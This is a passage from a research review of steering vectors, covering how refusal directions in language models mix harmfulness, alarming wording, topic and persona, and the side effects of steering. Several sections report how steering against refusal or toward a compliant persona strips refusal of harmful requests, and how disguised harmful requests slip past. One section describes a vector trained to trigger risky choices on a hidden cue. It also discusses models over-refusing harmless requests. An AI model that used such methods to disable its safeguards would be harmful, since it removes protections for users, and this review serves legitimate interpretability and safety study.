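Other robust methods did worse. Most gave nearly the same vector as the ordinary average, and one often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these methods did poorly because the activations were not normally distributed, and probably also because the activations had more dimensions than there were examples. Increasing the training set from 800 pairs to 8,068 made the results less variable but did not remove the effect of corruption, as the additive model predicts.

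Robust averaging could even worsen a topic imbalance. If 90% of the positive examples are on one topic, the other 10% are unusual, so robust averaging gives them less weight and increases the imbalance. In the earlier example with topic frequencies of 90% and 10%, discarding the minority in each set would change the frequencies to 100% and 0% and lower the cosine similarity with the concept from 0.45 to 0.37. In the data that Yuan and Vlachos used, every successful attempt had the same label, so there was no minority to discard and robust averaging would leave the label in the vector.

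## What does the refusal direction contain besides refusal?

The refusal direction also contains information about how harmful a request is, how alarming its wording is, and possibly what its topic is. The examples usually used to compute the direction cannot separate these from refusal, because most requests that models refuse are harmful. Better-controlled experiments suggest that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. Researchers disagree about whether refusal has one direction or several, and some of the variety they report probably comes from their choice of examples.

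### How researchers estimate it

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compute it from 450 harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 450 everyday instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They give every request the same system prompt (general instructions placed before the user's message) and take the activation at the last token before the model answers.

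A request to make a bomb differs from a request to make a cake in harmfulness, topic and wording, and in whether the model refuses it. Collections can differ in length too. In the additive model, suppose that refusal contributes v and harmfulness contributes b. If a model refuses 97% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, the expected direction is

0.97v + b + (terms for topic, wording and length)

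Nearly all of both vectors enters the direction. Other pairs of sets leave different mixtures.

| Positive set | Negative set | Main differences left in the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Refusal, harmfulness, topic, wording, length |
| Harmful requests the model refused | Harmful requests the model answered | Refusal, severity of harm, topic, wording |
| Harmless requests the model refused | Harmless requests the model answered | Refusal, alarming wording, topic |
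| Requests with a harmful word added | The same requests with a neutral word added | The word, any harm it implies, refusal |

The effect of request length is the hardest to judge because none of the experiments below varies it. Taking the activation at a single token avoids the distortion that length can cause in an average over tokens, but that activation could still reflect how long the request was.

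### Alarming words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added an unrelated harmful word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that eight open models had all answered. Refusal rates rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a separate chat, one of the models could usually identify the word that did not belong, but it still refused more often when the word was present.

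Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words to test whether different words have the same effect. Each pair had a harmful word and a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harmful one, which cancels the rest of the prompt and the effect of adding any word. In Qwen3.5-4B, 30% of the difference was common to all prompts and words, 32% depended on the prompt, 15% depended on the word, and the remaining 23% was specific to particular combinations of prompt and word.

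For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with the common part. The common part also predicted changes in refusal for prompts and words not used to compute it. When Zhang and colleagues added it to unmodified prompts, refusal rose by 4 to 39 percentage points across the eight models. Harmful collections contain many more such words than harmless ones, so the usual refusal direction should include this shift.

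The shift is less clearly a nuisance feature. In one test with harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of its refusals. The word may therefore have changed how the model interpreted the request, and so how harmful the request seemed. The makeup of the difference also depends on the token where it is measured. At the added word, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The part common across words made up most of the difference only at the end of the prompt.

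Real harm appears to affect refusal more than alarming words do when a request has both. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming words separately and found that a Qwen model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. The words could not have raised a refusal rate that was already 100%, but their effect on harmful requests was still small in a model that refused less often.

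### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes from the chat template. At each position, they computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless requests, then checked which average the activations for the mistakes resembled more.

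| Request | At the end of the instruction, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, but a few tokens later they group by whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the later position. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, but in Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

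That low value is weak evidence on its own, because the two directions come from different tokens, which could lower their similarity even if they represented the same concept. The choice of examples can also lower it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* first reported a similarity of about 0.1 between harm and refusal, then traced much of the apparent separation to harmless requests that the model had refused and that contained alarming words. However, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the direction for harm and the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer of a multilingual model.

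Zhao and colleagues designed a stronger test, which they call the reply inversion task. They describe a user's request to the model, ask whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request should now produce an agreeable word and a harmless one a negative word, the reverse of the usual pattern. They then steer the model with each direction:

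- For a harmless request, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No".
- For a harmful request, the normal answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes it to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

The harmfulness direction makes a model decline an ordinary request but say "Certainly" in this task. A direction that only promoted refusal words could not do both, so this one probably affects how the model judges the request.

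The result for the refusal direction is more open to dispute. A commenter on the LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, because a model that refused would decline to answer. On this view, the test might show that the direction fails to cause refusal. The post's author replied that the prompt allows only two answers and that the refusal rate in this task is the rate of "No". The author suggested that the direction mostly triggers words associated with refusal, and left open whether models have a deeper concept of declining. The author expected a mixture of refusals and answers similar to "No" without the forced choice.

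The harmful requests provide better evidence because the refusal direction changes the answer to a false "No", as it would if it promoted negative words regardless of the question. For harmless requests, the answer would stay "No" even if the direction did nothing.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed a mean-difference direction for refusal in OLMo-3-7B before and after chat training. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, although half of the data was enough to reproduce each one almost perfectly. Directions for moral content changed much less, with a similarity of 0.757. The original model can already represent topic and wording, so if these made up most of the refusal direction, the two versions should have been more alike. This suggests that most of the direction comes from what the model learned about refusing.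 However, the activations come from a chat template token that means little to a model without chat training, so information about the request may not have gathered at that token in the original model.

### Comparing refused and answered harmful requests

Another way to remove harmfulness from the direction is to use harmful requests in both sets. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) subtract the average activation over harmful requests that the model answered from the average over those it refused. They reason that this reduces features of harmful content and leaves those related to refusal.

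The contrast removes harmfulness as a yes-or-no feature but not its severity. The requests are sorted by whether the model refuses them, and it probably refuses the most blatant ones. If severity ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.9 for refused requests and 0.5 for answered ones, the direction still contains 40% of the harmfulness vector.

Wording can re-enter the direction in the same way. Suppose half of harmful requests contain an alarming word, and the model refuses 70% of those and 40% of the rest. This gap is similar to the increases Zhang and colleagues measured in Qwen3.5-4B. In this example, 63.6% of the refused requests contain an alarming word, compared with 33.3% of the answered ones. Even if the original collection were perfectly balanced, the direction would contain about 30% of the vector for alarming words. It would also pick up any topic the model is cautious about.

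Using the same request in both sets would not solve this, because the model's activation at the last token of the prompt is identical whether it then refuses or answers. A direction computed at that token needs different requests in the two sets, and usually something about those requests explains why the model refused some and answered others.

Kwon and colleagues report that a refusal signal separated harmful requests from mathematics questions more consistently than two alternatives. But they apparently built the signal for this comparison from ordinary collections of harmful and harmless requests, so the result does not show whether contrasting refused requests with answered ones gives a cleaner direction.

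### One direction or several?

The evidence for a single refusal direction is mostly behavioural. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control refusal, and Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a direction computed in one language works in others. Since the words differ between languages, the direction cannot consist only of a particular vocabulary. It could still contain harmfulness or topic, because the examples in each language may be equally harmful and cover the same topics.

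In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue that refusal involves several directions. They computed 11, one for each category of request, using 32 requests that a model should decline or tends to decline and 32 that it should answer. Some categories involve safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others involve requests that are incomplete, impossible for the model, or based on the idea that it is human. The requests came from the collections WildGuardMix, SorryBench and CoCoNot. The table gives cosine similarities in Gemma-2-9B, averaged from the values for individual pairs of directions.

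| Directions compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The four SorryBench categories with each other | 0.81 |
| CoCoNot safety with SorryBench | 0.85 |
| WildGuardMix safety with SorryBench | 0.65 |
| CoCoNot non-safety categories with each other | 0.64 |
| SorryBench with CoCoNot non-safety | 0.48 |
| WildGuardMix safety with CoCoNot non-safety | 0.24 |

The type of refusal clearly affects how similar the directions are. CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to the SorryBench directions than to the other CoCoNot directions, with which its average similarity is 0.64. But the choice of examples also seems to matter. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless requests from WildGuardMix. For nine of those, the positive set comes from a different collection, so all nine include any general difference between the collections, which makes them look more alike. The WildGuardMix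 safety direction doesn't include this difference, which may be why its similarities are lower.

Sharing a negative set raises the similarity even without such a difference. If two positive averages and the common negative average all lie at the same distance from a central point, in perpendicular directions, the two mean differences have a cosine similarity of 0.5, although the positive sets have nothing in common. Token position has a similar effect. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the end of the prompt vary along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions, so unrelated directions there can reach similarities of 0.4 to 0.5. Many of the values Joad and colleagues report are between 0.4 and 0.6, so they are weak evidence of a shared refusal component.

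Joad and colleagues also tested whether topic explains the differences between their directions. They used a language model to sort the declined requests into 18 subjects and found that each of the 11 categories covered many of them. Politics and law appeared in every category, and technology and health each appeared in ten. They conclude that subject matter alone cannot explain the differences. But contamination depends on how often a topic appears in each set, and two categories can both include politics in very different proportions. They also left the harmless requests out of the comparison, so it does not test how much topic contributes to each direction.

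In a second test, they rewrote the requests used to compute a direction, keeping the topic but changing the expected type of refusal. They then steered Gemma with the new direction and classified the reasons it gave in 50 answers. When they turned safety requests into ones beyond the model's abilities, refusals based on ability or identity rose from 6 without steering to 26 with it. Three rewrites the other way, towards safety, raised safety-based refusals by only 4 to 7, and two other rewrites had no clear effect. The largest change suggests that the type of refusal can affect a direction independently of topic. However, the rewriting also changed the wording, and they did not compare the results with answers steered by the original direction.

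The 11 directions had very similar effects on whether Gemma refused. The model had refused half of the test prompts and answered the other half. At the main steering strength, every direction raised refusal from 50% to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones. Differences can be hard to see when refusal is this close to 100%, and at moderate strengths the safety directions raised refusal faster than the others. The style of refusal also varied, with some directions making the model stress that it was not human and others making it mention illegality or ask what the user meant.

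To explain the similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active more often in declined requests than in harmless ones. Any two categories had at least 73% of their top 1,000 features in common. They conclude that refusals share a core of features and that each category adds some of its own. Comparing every category with the same pool of harmless requests weakens this evidence too, because any feature that is rare in the pool can rank highly for every category.

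These results are consistent with a shared component that causes refusal, plus additional features for the reason and style of the refusal. A vector can contain enough of the shared component to cause refusal while pointing mostly in other directions, so many different vectors could have the same effect on behaviour.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model over-refuses when it declines a legitimate request, such as identifying the sentiment of a violent sentence, because the request resembles a harmful one. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B with five tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and decoding ciphers. They computed the average activation for refused harmless requests and for refused harmful requests, and subtracted the average for answered harmless requests from each. The two resulting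 directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17.

Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusals of harmful requests share one direction, while over-refusal has a different one for each task. Activations grouped strongly by task, and over-refused requests lay within their own task's group. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, separation was 0.45 by task and 0.17 by behaviour within tasks.

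Much of this structure could come from the examples. Each task has its own fixed instruction, such as "Translate the following sentence", and a classifier could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer. Comparing refused and answered requests within one task cancels the effect of that instruction. But the rest of the text also differs between tasks, since a cipher looks very different from a violent sentence. The within-task directions could therefore differ even if the model had only one mechanism for over-refusal. The within-task directions were also short, which makes them more sensitive to noise.

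If the model over-refuses more often in translation than in sentiment analysis, pooling the tasks will also add a difference between them to the refusal direction. Maskey and colleagues found that the distance between refused and answered requests was larger when they pooled tasks, which they attribute to mixing. They also found that over-refusals needed more dimensions than harmful refusals to account for 80% of their variation. That may be a property of the model, but over-refusal examples drawn from more varied tasks would produce the same result.

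A classifier could tell over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly at the first layer. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the requests came from different datasets with different vocabulary, so the classifier may have relied on wording. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a difference between the two groups of requests than of a difference between two refusal mechanisms. Testing whether the mechanisms differ would require using the same sensitive sentences in every task.

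### Refusal and persona

A model's persona can also affect whether it refuses. Zhong and Li computed a persona direction in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by taking activations under instructions to be compliant minus activations under instructions to be non-compliant. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.28 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama, so the compliant persona is not simply the opposite of refusal.

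Steering the models towards the compliant persona reduced refusal of harmful requests from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. Part of this fall reflects general damage to the models. In Llama, 56% of the steered answers were classed as incoherent or only partly responsive. Strong steering could also move activations some way against the refusal direction, even though the persona and refusal directions have a similarity of only −0.18.

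Zhong and Li argue that persona acts late in the network, after the model has computed whether to refuse. Their strongest evidence is that removing the persona component restored refusal in Llama to 97%, while removing a random direction did not. But they removed the component at the same layer where they had added it, so the test mostly undid the steering. This confirms that the added vector caused the change, but it is weaker evidence of where persona normally acts.

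The variety here more likely comes from the model than from the requests, because the model's behaviour changed while the harmful requests stayed the same. The refusal direction was computed from requests that all had the same system prompt, which asked for a helpful assistant. That prompt was in both the harmful and harmless sets, so subtracting their means would cancel its effect except for its interaction with refusal. The direction therefore describes refusal by a helpful assistant, and using a different persona in both sets could give a different direction without any contamination.

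## Does contamination explain the side effects of steering?

Contamination probably explains some side effects of steering, but not all of them. Even a direction free of nuisance features would make a model slightly worse at predicting text, and a pure refusal direction would still change how the model treats harmful requests. The clearest sign of contamination is the overlap between directions for different human values, which arises at least partly because researchers built them all from the same kind of prompt. Researchers did not rebalance the training data in the main experiments on side effects, so the share of side effects due to contamination is unknown.

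### Side effects in three experiments

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal. They looked for three kinds of side effect: lost fluency and general ability, weaker refusal of plainly harmful requests, and weaker refusal of harmful requests disguised with extra text meant to get around refusals.

The positive set for the mean difference contained harmless requests with helpful answers, and many of these requests sounded alarming. The negative set contained harmless requests that sounded alarming, with refusals. To preserve the model's caution, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests with refusals to the positive set. The table gives percentages before and after steering with the resulting direction.

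| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers to disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

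Steering reduced over-refusal and mostly preserved general ability, but it made every model less safe with disguised requests. Four other steering methods, including linear probes and trained vectors, had the same side effect. Leaving the harmful requests out of the positive set made little difference. Goyal and Daumé report a similar pattern from steering models to reduce hallucinations.

Two of the columns that suggest steering has few side effects are weaker evidence than they look. Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength and position that best separated alarming requests from truly harmful ones, so the small losses on plain harmful requests are partly a result of that choice. Gemma's general-knowledge score had little room to fall, since 29% on a four-option test is already close to guessing.

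Steering towards traits with no obvious link to refusal can also change how often a model refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built mean-difference vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and awareness of being a language model, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering typically changed the share of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. When the harmful requests were disguised, the share rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. In Qwen models, the awareness vector made refusals of harmless requests rarer, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made them much more common.

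A third experiment measured spillover, which is when steering towards one value also changes others. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered answers to climate questions towards one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. To build each direction, they gave the model 1,255 questions with a persona that holds the value, then the same questions with a neutral prompt, and subtracted the averages. A language model judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasized each value more. A score of 50% means no difference. The net effect is the score for the target value minus the average score for the other three.

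| Direction in Llama-3.2-3B | Average cosine similarity between the four directions | Target value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.69 | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.06 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Mean difference, corrected for overlap | – | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that ordinary steering raises all four values together. The table supports a weaker claim, because the other values stayed at about 50% on average. A smaller test with 20 questions did show spillover, as the target reached 68% and the other values reached 64% at the same strength. In both tests, steering gave little control over which value the model emphasized.

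### Four possible causes

At least four causes could produce such side effects, and they lead to different predictions. The direction may contain nuisance features from its training data. The model may represent two concepts with overlapping directions, so that moving activations along one also moves them along the other. Strong steering may push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Or the intended behaviour may be too complicated for one fixed direction.

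| Cause | If researchers balance the training data | If they steer less strongly | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Side effect shrinks | Side effect and intended effect shrink together | Behaviour linked to the nuisance feature |
| Overlap in the model | Side effect remains | Side effect and intended effect shrink together | Behaviour linked to related concepts |
| Excessive strength | Side effect remains | Side effect shrinks faster than the intended effect | Fluency and ability in general |
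| No single direction | Side effect remains | Some inputs still move the wrong way | Different things on different inputs |

Only balancing the data can show whether two mean differences are similar because of contamination or because the concepts overlap in the model. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular vectors of length 2, and both positive sets contain a nuisance feature that neither negative set has, with length 3 and perpendicular to both concepts. The cosine similarity between the two mean differences is then 9/(4 + 9), or 0.69. A model that represents the concepts themselves with a similarity of 0.69 would give the same value with balanced data. Balancing the data would lower the similarity to 0 in the first case but would not change it in the second.

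### Overlap between values

The four mean-difference directions that Pan and colleagues computed had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.87. One component, present to a similar degree in all four, accounted for 77% of their combined squared length. Pan and colleagues describe it as a general tendency to be opinionated.

The training data could have produced this component. Every positive prompt contained a persona and no neutral prompt did, so having any persona has a frequency gap of 1 in all four directions. By the calculation above, the directions would be this similar if the effect of having a persona were about 1.5 times as long as the effect of each value.

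Results from the persona prompts support this explanation. When Pan and colleagues used the prompts as ordinary text on 20 questions, each persona raised the emphasis on its own value by an average of 2.2 points out of 10 and lowered it on the others by 0.3. If the values were inseparable inside the model, each persona should have raised the others too. The model could therefore keep the values separate when it read the prompts, even though the vectors from those prompts overlapped.

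The exception was the social justice persona, which also raised emphasis on future generations by 0.9 points. These two values had the most similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.87, so some of their overlap may be genuine. However, the future generations persona raised emphasis on social justice by only 0.05 points. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain this difference.

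A direct test would replace the neutral prompt with a different control persona for each value, one with strong views on something unrelated to that value. Personas would then be equally common in both sets. If the overlap came from the data, the directions should become much less similar and steering should become more specific.

Whether the overlap causes the spillover is less clear. The probe directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet their net effect was no better than that of the mean differences. Correcting the mean differences for overlap improved the net effect, but mainly by pushing the other values below 50%, meaning that the steered answers emphasized them less than the unsteered answers did. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction raised the net effect only from 1.0% to 3.4%. The overlap therefore matters, but removing it does not guarantee much control.

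### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues measured each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, this similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how the vectors changed the rate of unsafe answers to one type of disguised request. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction made models safer, and those that pointed against it made them less safe. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relationship. The published significance level for that model implies that it had only about nine vectors, so the percentages are imprecise.

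Removing the refusal component eliminated only a small part of the side effect, even though such a strong relationship suggests that the component causes it. When Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each vector before steering, the average change in unsafe answers shrank by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B.

Li and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons for this. Refusal may involve several directions, and later layers may recreate the refusal component after researchers remove it. If a trait vector affects refusal along several directions that tend to vary together, its cosine similarity with any one of them will predict the whole effect, but projecting out that direction will remove only part of the effect.

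The refusal direction is also an imperfect measure of refusal, because it contains harmfulness, topic and wording as well. A vector for hostile opinions might align with it because both partly represent harmful content. The similarity alone therefore would not show that steering with these vectors affects refusal itself, but the change in false refusals does.

The experiment does not show whether the trait vectors overlap with refusal because of their data or the model. Each pair of examples shared a question and differed only in the answer, so the vector includes whatever separates the two answers. If the answer that shows a trait usually agrees to a proposal, the vector will contain agreement in general, which could weaken refusal. Researchers could remove the agreement component by rewording half of the questions so that the same trait requires disagreement.

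Balancing would be harder for opposition to LGBTQ rights, because hostility is part of the concept and every answer that shows the trait expresses a hostile view. If the model represents hostile views and harmful requests in similar ways, the overlap is in the model's own representations and should remain whatever wording is used.

### Would a pure direction keep the model safe?

The over-refusal experiment shows how a side effect can arise without contamination. Suppose refusal contributes a vector r to the activation, alarming wording contributes a, and real harm contributes m. Suppose also that the positive set consists of equal numbers of alarming and ordinary requests, all with helpful answers. The mean difference is then

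(a + 0)/2 − (a + r) = −r − a/2

The term −a/2 is contamination, because alarming wording is more common in the negative set. If Goyal and Daumé add an equal number of harmful requests with refusals to the positive set, and these requests also sound alarming, the mean difference becomes

(a + 0 + a + m + r)/3 − (a + r) = ⅔(−r − a/2 + m/2)

Apart from its length, the new direction is the previous direction plus half of the harmfulness vector. It still pushes every request away from refusal, which may be why the extra examples changed so little.

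Using the same alarming requests in both sets would remove a, the unwanted effect of alarming words, and leave −r. But subtracting a pure refusal vector also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because a fixed vector can't be limited to harmless requests by balancing the data.

Even if steering lowers every request's refusal score equally, it could cause a larger drop in safe answers to disguised harmful requests than to plain ones, because the model was already less likely to refuse the disguised ones. To estimate this effect, suppose refusal scores follow a bell curve and the model answers safely whenever the score is above a threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, a push that reduces safe answers to plain harmful requests from 97% to 93% would then reduce safe answers to disguised ones from 55% to 39%. The measured figure was 27%, so a uniform push would account for 16 of the 28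 points lost.

By the same calculation, a uniform push accounts for 11 of 15 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 4 of 16 in Qwen. This explanation fails for Gemma, where safe answers to plain harmful requests increased. The estimates are rough because they depend on small changes in the answers to plain requests, but they suggest that something besides a uniform push also contributes. Goyal and Daumé found that disguised harmful requests have activations close to those of harmless ones, so later layers may respond to the steering vector as they would for a harmless request.

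One of the five methods projected the refusal direction out of the over-refusal direction to avoid the problem, but it still reduced safe answers to disguised requests by 9 to 25 points. This result, like that of the projection by Li and colleagues, suggests that removing one known direction leaves much of the side effect in place.

### The cost of stronger steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect some loss of general performance from any steering vector. They measure performance by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the words that actually come next. In their simplified model, steering with a small strength α raises cross-entropy by approximately

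½ α² × V

Here V is the average variance of the vector's changes to the scores of possible next tokens. The effect has no term proportional to α because training has brought cross-entropy to a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. Even a pure direction therefore raises cross-entropy. Halving the strength cuts this increase to a quarter, while the intended effect at first falls only by about half.

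Contamination can add to V. In the earlier example of a concept and a topic, suppose that steps of equal length along the two vectors cause unrelated changes of equal size in token scores. For the mildly contaminated direction (2, 1), V is proportional to 4 + 1 = 5, and the topic accounts for a fifth of it. For the badly contaminated direction (2, 4), V is proportional to 4 + 16 = 20, and the topic accounts for four-fifths. Balancing the topics would remove the topic's share and leave the concept's, without weakening the push towards the concept.

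With very strong steering, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This happens because the model rescales its activations before it computes the next token, which shrinks the prompt's contribution when the vector is huge. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models and found, as predicted, that cross-entropy rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at high strength.

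At that point, the most likely words give a rough view of what the vector contains. For joy, they included "happiness" and "laughter". For optimism, they included "cheerful" but also "religious", and for lying, "thieves" but also "spiritual". The odd words could come from contamination or from associations in the model itself.

Excessive steering strength can therefore explain lost fluency, but it does not explain the changes in refusal well. Most of the models that Goyal and Daumé steered became less safe but remained fluent and kept most of their general knowledge. The clearest exception was Qwen steered with a trained vector, which cut its MMLU score from 62% to 33% and badly damaged its fluency.

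Steering strength does not explain the spillover between values either. In the 20-question test, Pan and colleagues tripled the strength of the uncorrected mean difference. The target score rose from 62.5% to 74.4%, while the score for the other values stayed between 63% and 65%. If contamination or overlap in the model caused the spillover, the score for the other values should also have risen, at least at first, so this result does not fit those explanations well. One possible reason is that, in the theory, words unrelated to the concept reach their highest probability at a lower strength than the concept's own words. But with only 20 questions, differences of ten points can arise by chance.

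### When one direction is not enough

Some steering failures seem to occur because the behaviour has no single direction. The main evidence comes from *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which found the link described earlier between steering success and agreement among training pairs. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about half of the questions, and with some types of training prompt the average effect was negative.

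The positive and negative activations for these behaviours also overlapped heavily along the mean difference, but for the easiest behaviours they formed two separate groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that separation along the directions of two trained classifiers also predicted steering success, so the finding is not specific to the mean difference.

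Unreliable vectors can still be stable. For most of the 36 behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs. This requires surprisingly little agreement between pairs. If each pair's difference has a cosine similarity of c with the true average, and the rest is independent noise, a vector from n pairs will have a similarity of about

1/√(1 + (1/c² − 1)/n)

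With n = 100, this reaches 0.9 when c is only 0.2. A researcher can therefore get almost the same vector from every sample even though the difference within a typical pair points about 78 degrees away from it.

Nuisance features can lower or raise the agreement between pairs, so this agreement is more useful for predicting whether a vector will have an effect than for identifying what caused the effect.

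The effect of a vector can also depend on the question. When Pan and colleagues estimated how small steps along each direction changed the emphasis on each value, the standard deviation across questions was almost 12 times the average effect. Much of that variation was noise in the scoring, but the effects were largest for complex policy questions and smallest for purely factual ones. A linear approximation was accurate only when steering changed an activation by less than 1% of its length, but effective steering changed it by about 15%. At that size, later layers can respond differently to the same vector.

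This dependence on context can sometimes help. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. Although they added the vector to every prompt, the model behaved as intended on almost all new examples of the same kind. The behaviour disappeared when they restored the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so the vector may work by making the model attend to the trigger. A fixed vector can therefore have conditional effects, but this one was trained to have them, whereas a mean difference only describes how two averages differ.

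### Why successful steering does not show that a direction is pure

Very different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues also studied models that learn a fact from indirect clues. In one task, the training data gave distances and compass directions between other cities and "City 12345", and the model had to name the city. In another, the data gave inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model had to describe the function. They could teach the model either kind of fact by training one vector and adding it wherever the code name appeared.

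They compared each trained vector with the average difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name across many sentences. Both kinds of vector worked in early layers, but their cosine similarity was very low. For functions, a trained vector was no closer to the average for its own function than to the averages for others. Even vectors from repeated training runs on the same function had low similarity to one another.

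Two vectors that point in very different directions can steer a behaviour equally well, because steering tests measure only a vector's effect on the output, and much of the vector may contribute little to that effect. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the only direction that affects the tested behaviour, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to that direction and to each other. Their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, yet they have the same effect on the behaviour. The direction that matters accounts for only 9% of each vector's squared length. The other 91% could be contamination that the test misses but that affects answers to other questions.

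The nuisance feature can also make the test succeed, as the answer label seems to have done in the experiment on entailment and contradiction. A direction that points mostly towards a nuisance feature can still partly work, as in the planted-topic experiment.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares training prompts and reports that vectors that steered about equally well had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, an angle of 86 degrees. If the behaviour has one pure direction, that direction cannot be less than 43 degrees from both vectors in the least similar pair, so at least one of them has a cosine similarity of 0.73 or less with it.

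Part of that angle may have a cause other than contamination. Some prompts ended with an answer, and the researchers took the activation at the answer token. Others stopped just before the answer, when the model had yet to produce one. The model might represent the same behaviour differently at these two points, which would mean there are two pure directions. But even vectors from prompts that all stopped before the answer were only moderately similar, at 0.32 to 0.44. By the same reasoning, at least one of each pair must have a similarity of 0.85 or less with any single pure direction at that position.

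## Can better-chosen examples cancel the context?

Better-chosen examples can cancel any part of the context that a researcher identifies and makes equally common in both sets, but not a feature that nobody thought to balance or one that always accompanies the concept. The table lists the main designs, from least control to most.

| Design | What cancels | What remains besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
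| Unmatched negative set | Whatever the two sources happen to share | Every other difference between the sources |
| Broad average | What the positive set shares with text in general | Whatever else is unusual about the positive set |
| Counterbalanced subtraction | Features common to two chosen sets | Whatever is distinctive about the negative set, with a minus sign |
| Minimal pairs | Everything that stays the same within a pair | Anything that changes along with the concept |
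| Crossed design | Every feature the researcher crosses with the concept | Features left uncrossed, and average interactions |
| Averaging within strata | The features that define the strata | Features that nobody recorded |

An unmatched set can still cancel some of the context. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* subtracts activations on Alpaca instructions from activations on medical questions to cancel ordinary assistant behaviour. The medical subject remains, as intended, but so do the style and length of the medical questions.

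### Subtracting a broad average

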